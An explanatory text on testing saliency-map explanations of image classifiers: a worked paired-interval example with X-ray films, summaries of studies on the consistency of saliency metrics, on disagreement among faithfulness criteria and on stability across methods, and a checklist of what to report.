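A team explains the "pneumonia" logit of an X-ray network with SmoothGrad. Two maps of the same unaltered film have an average SSIM of 0.95. Motion blur lowers the logit by 2.0 and the similarity by 0.30, to 0.65. As a control, the team reduces the contrast of each original film until the logit also falls by 2.0, without looking at the maps. The control lowers similarity by 0.22, to 0.73. The excess drop in similarity under blur is 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08.

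These are the losses of similarity for the ten films:

| Film | Blur | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 8 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

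The differences have a standard deviation of 0.049, so the standard error of their average is $0.049/\sqrt{10} = 0.0155$. For ten pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.26 standard errors on each side:

$$0.08 \pm 2.26 \times 0.0155 = 0.045 \text{ to } 0.115$$

If the team ignored the pairing and treated the two columns as separate groups of films, the interval would run from −0.001 to 0.161 and include zero. Resampling the films gives an interval of about 0.05 to 0.11, which is slightly too narrow, as usually happens with so few films. The team should therefore publish the paired interval it calculated first.

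Blur changes these maps more than a contrast reduction with the same effect on the logit, so the fall in the logit alone can't account for the whole change. But this doesn't prove that SmoothGrad is unfaithful. Blur destroys fine texture, while lower contrast leaves most of it visible, so the network may have switched to different evidence only on the blurred films, in which case a faithful map would have to change more on them.

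The other 0.22 need not be a correct response to the lower logit either. The control also alters the pixels, so an erratic method could produce much of that 0.22. The excess also depends on the control. Noise tuned to produce the same logit drop might lower similarity by 0.35, which would make the excess negative. Testing two or three different controls would show how much the conclusion depends on this choice.

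### How consistent the metrics are

A narrow interval is not evidence that the metric measures faithfulness. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) used methods from psychological testing to check how consistent removal scores are. They tested four saliency methods and an edge detector, using one convolutional network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The study tested three scores. Two measure the average fall in the predicted class's probability as the tester removes up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one starting with the most important pixels and the other with the least important. The third is the correlation between each pixel's saliency value and the fall in probability when the tester changes only that pixel.

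For each score, they ranked the methods separately on all 10,000 test images and measured how well these rankings agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. These are the results for the four saliency methods:

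| Score | Removed pixels set to average colour | Removed pixels set to random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Least important first, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| One pixel at a time | 0.04 | 0.09 |

Including the edge detector raised the highest value to only 0.48. Tomsett and colleagues conclude that a method's average score is a poor guide to its performance on new images. This is right for a single new image, but the averages over 10,000 images were very precise. Low agreement could also mean that different methods really are better on different images. A tester can show this variation by publishing the share of images on which one method beats another. In the invented example, blur changed the map more than the control did on nine of the ten films, with one tie.

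The scores were also inconsistent. When the researchers replaced pixels with the average colour, gradient times input ranked best if they started with the most important pixels and worst if they started with the least important. In the second test, the edge detector and one saliency method that resembles it did best, although an edge detector doesn't use the network.

For SHAP, the two removal scores had a correlation of 0.77 across images. Because a large fall in confidence is good in one test and bad in the other, SHAP maps that did well on one test tended to do badly on the other. One likely reason is that the model's confidence falls sharply on some images whichever pixels are removed. Random-order baselines are meant to reduce this effect, which mixes the model's sensitivity to missing pixels with the quality of the map.

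The model's confidence also contributed to the reversal. SHAP and gradient times input give some pixels negative scores, and the least-important-first test removed the most negative ones first. Both methods did worse than random order on the full test set, but better than random order on the 1,600 images where the model's confidence was 0.8 or less. Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network, and they warn that metrics can be unreliable without claiming that they always are. They advise testers to use several metrics and to run these consistency checks on their own data.

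### When faithfulness criteria disagree

Better measurement may not remove such disagreements. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give an example in which three common criteria each prefer a different map, with no sampling noise. The model has four features and a score of 20 when all are present. The criteria are:

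- Infidelity, the average squared difference between each feature's saliency score and the fall in the model's score when that feature alone is missing. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency, the fall in the model's score when only the two highest-ranked features remain. Lower is better.
- Comprehensiveness, the fall when those two features are missing. Higher is better.

| Saliency scores of the four features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
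|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The first map exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature. Removing the third or fourth feature alone lowers the score by only 2 or 1, but removing both lowers it by 19. Each can largely compensate for the loss of the other, so a test that removes one feature at a time misses their joint importance.

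The example proves that the criteria can reverse a ranking, but it doesn't show how often this happens with real models. Shanklin and colleagues use it to argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. A map doesn't come with a precise claim, so people can read it as a prediction of what removing each feature would do, a list of features that are enough for the model's prediction, or a list of features the model's prediction depends on. The tester has to choose one reading and justify it by the map's purpose.

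They illustrate this with the notices that US lenders must send to rejected loan applicants. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit add 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. But correcting either joint factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

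Adding metrics to a report helps only if the tester explains what each one measures. Averaging two metrics that disagree hides the disagreement without resolving it.

### What a stability claim applies to

The choice of saliency method can also reverse a comparison between models. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. They compared each network's saliency maps before and after fine-tuning, using two relatives of Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. To keep accuracy from affecting the comparison, they used only the 2,430 of 3,354 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning.

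They rescale each map to run from 0 to 1, and their main measure is the overlap between the areas where each map exceeds 0.2. They also report the Pearson correlation between the maps.

| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet201 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
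| ResNet50V2 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

When stability is measured by overlap, InceptionV3 has the most stable maps under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 has the most stable maps under Grad-CAM++. Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable on the evidence of one method. A researcher should either test at least two methods with different mathematical foundations or limit the claim to the method tested. Elangovan and Ting also want makers of medical software to name the saliency method when they apply for approval, and to repeat the validation if they change the method.

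Their own table supports the broader conclusion that stability depends on the similarity measure as well as on the model and the method. They describe ResNet50V2 as unstable with both methods, yet by correlation it is the most stable network with both. The overlap figures are also hard to interpret without a reference level, because two unrelated areas that each cover 80% of a picture would overlap by about 0.67.

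A claim should include everything it depends on. In the invented X-ray example, the team could write, "On ten films, motion blur reduced the SSIM of this network's SmoothGrad maps for 'pneumonia' by 0.08 more than a contrast reduction with the same logit drop (95% interval 0.045 to 0.115)." This claim covers only the network, saliency method and perturbations tested, and it doesn't use the word "faithful". "The model's explanations are unstable under blur" would go well beyond the evidence.

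### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for the saliency method itself, which asks for choices such as the baseline and the perturbations used to compute the map. A paired test needs these further details:

- **Accuracy on both members of the pair.** Give accuracy on the original and the perturbed images, and the share of individual predictions that changed.
- **Retention.** Give the filtering rule and the number of pairs before and after it, separately for each model and perturbation, because the surviving images may be easier than the rest.
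- **Confidence shift.** Give both the average change and the average absolute change among the retained pairs. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also separates whether predictions became more or less decisive from whether confidence still matched correctness.
- **Class explained.** State whether the maps explain the original prediction, the new prediction or the true label, and whether they explain a logit or a probability. For a removal test, also state which class's confidence the score uses, because Poolpol and colleagues note that this choice affects the result.
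- **Reference levels.** Give the similarity for repeated maps, unrelated images and random maps, using the same measure and the same preprocessing as the main result.
- **Results by severity.** Give a separate result for each type and strength of perturbation. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Model had an average accuracy of 0.32 at the highest severity, but this ranged from 0.08 under Gaussian noise to 0.52 when patches were masked.
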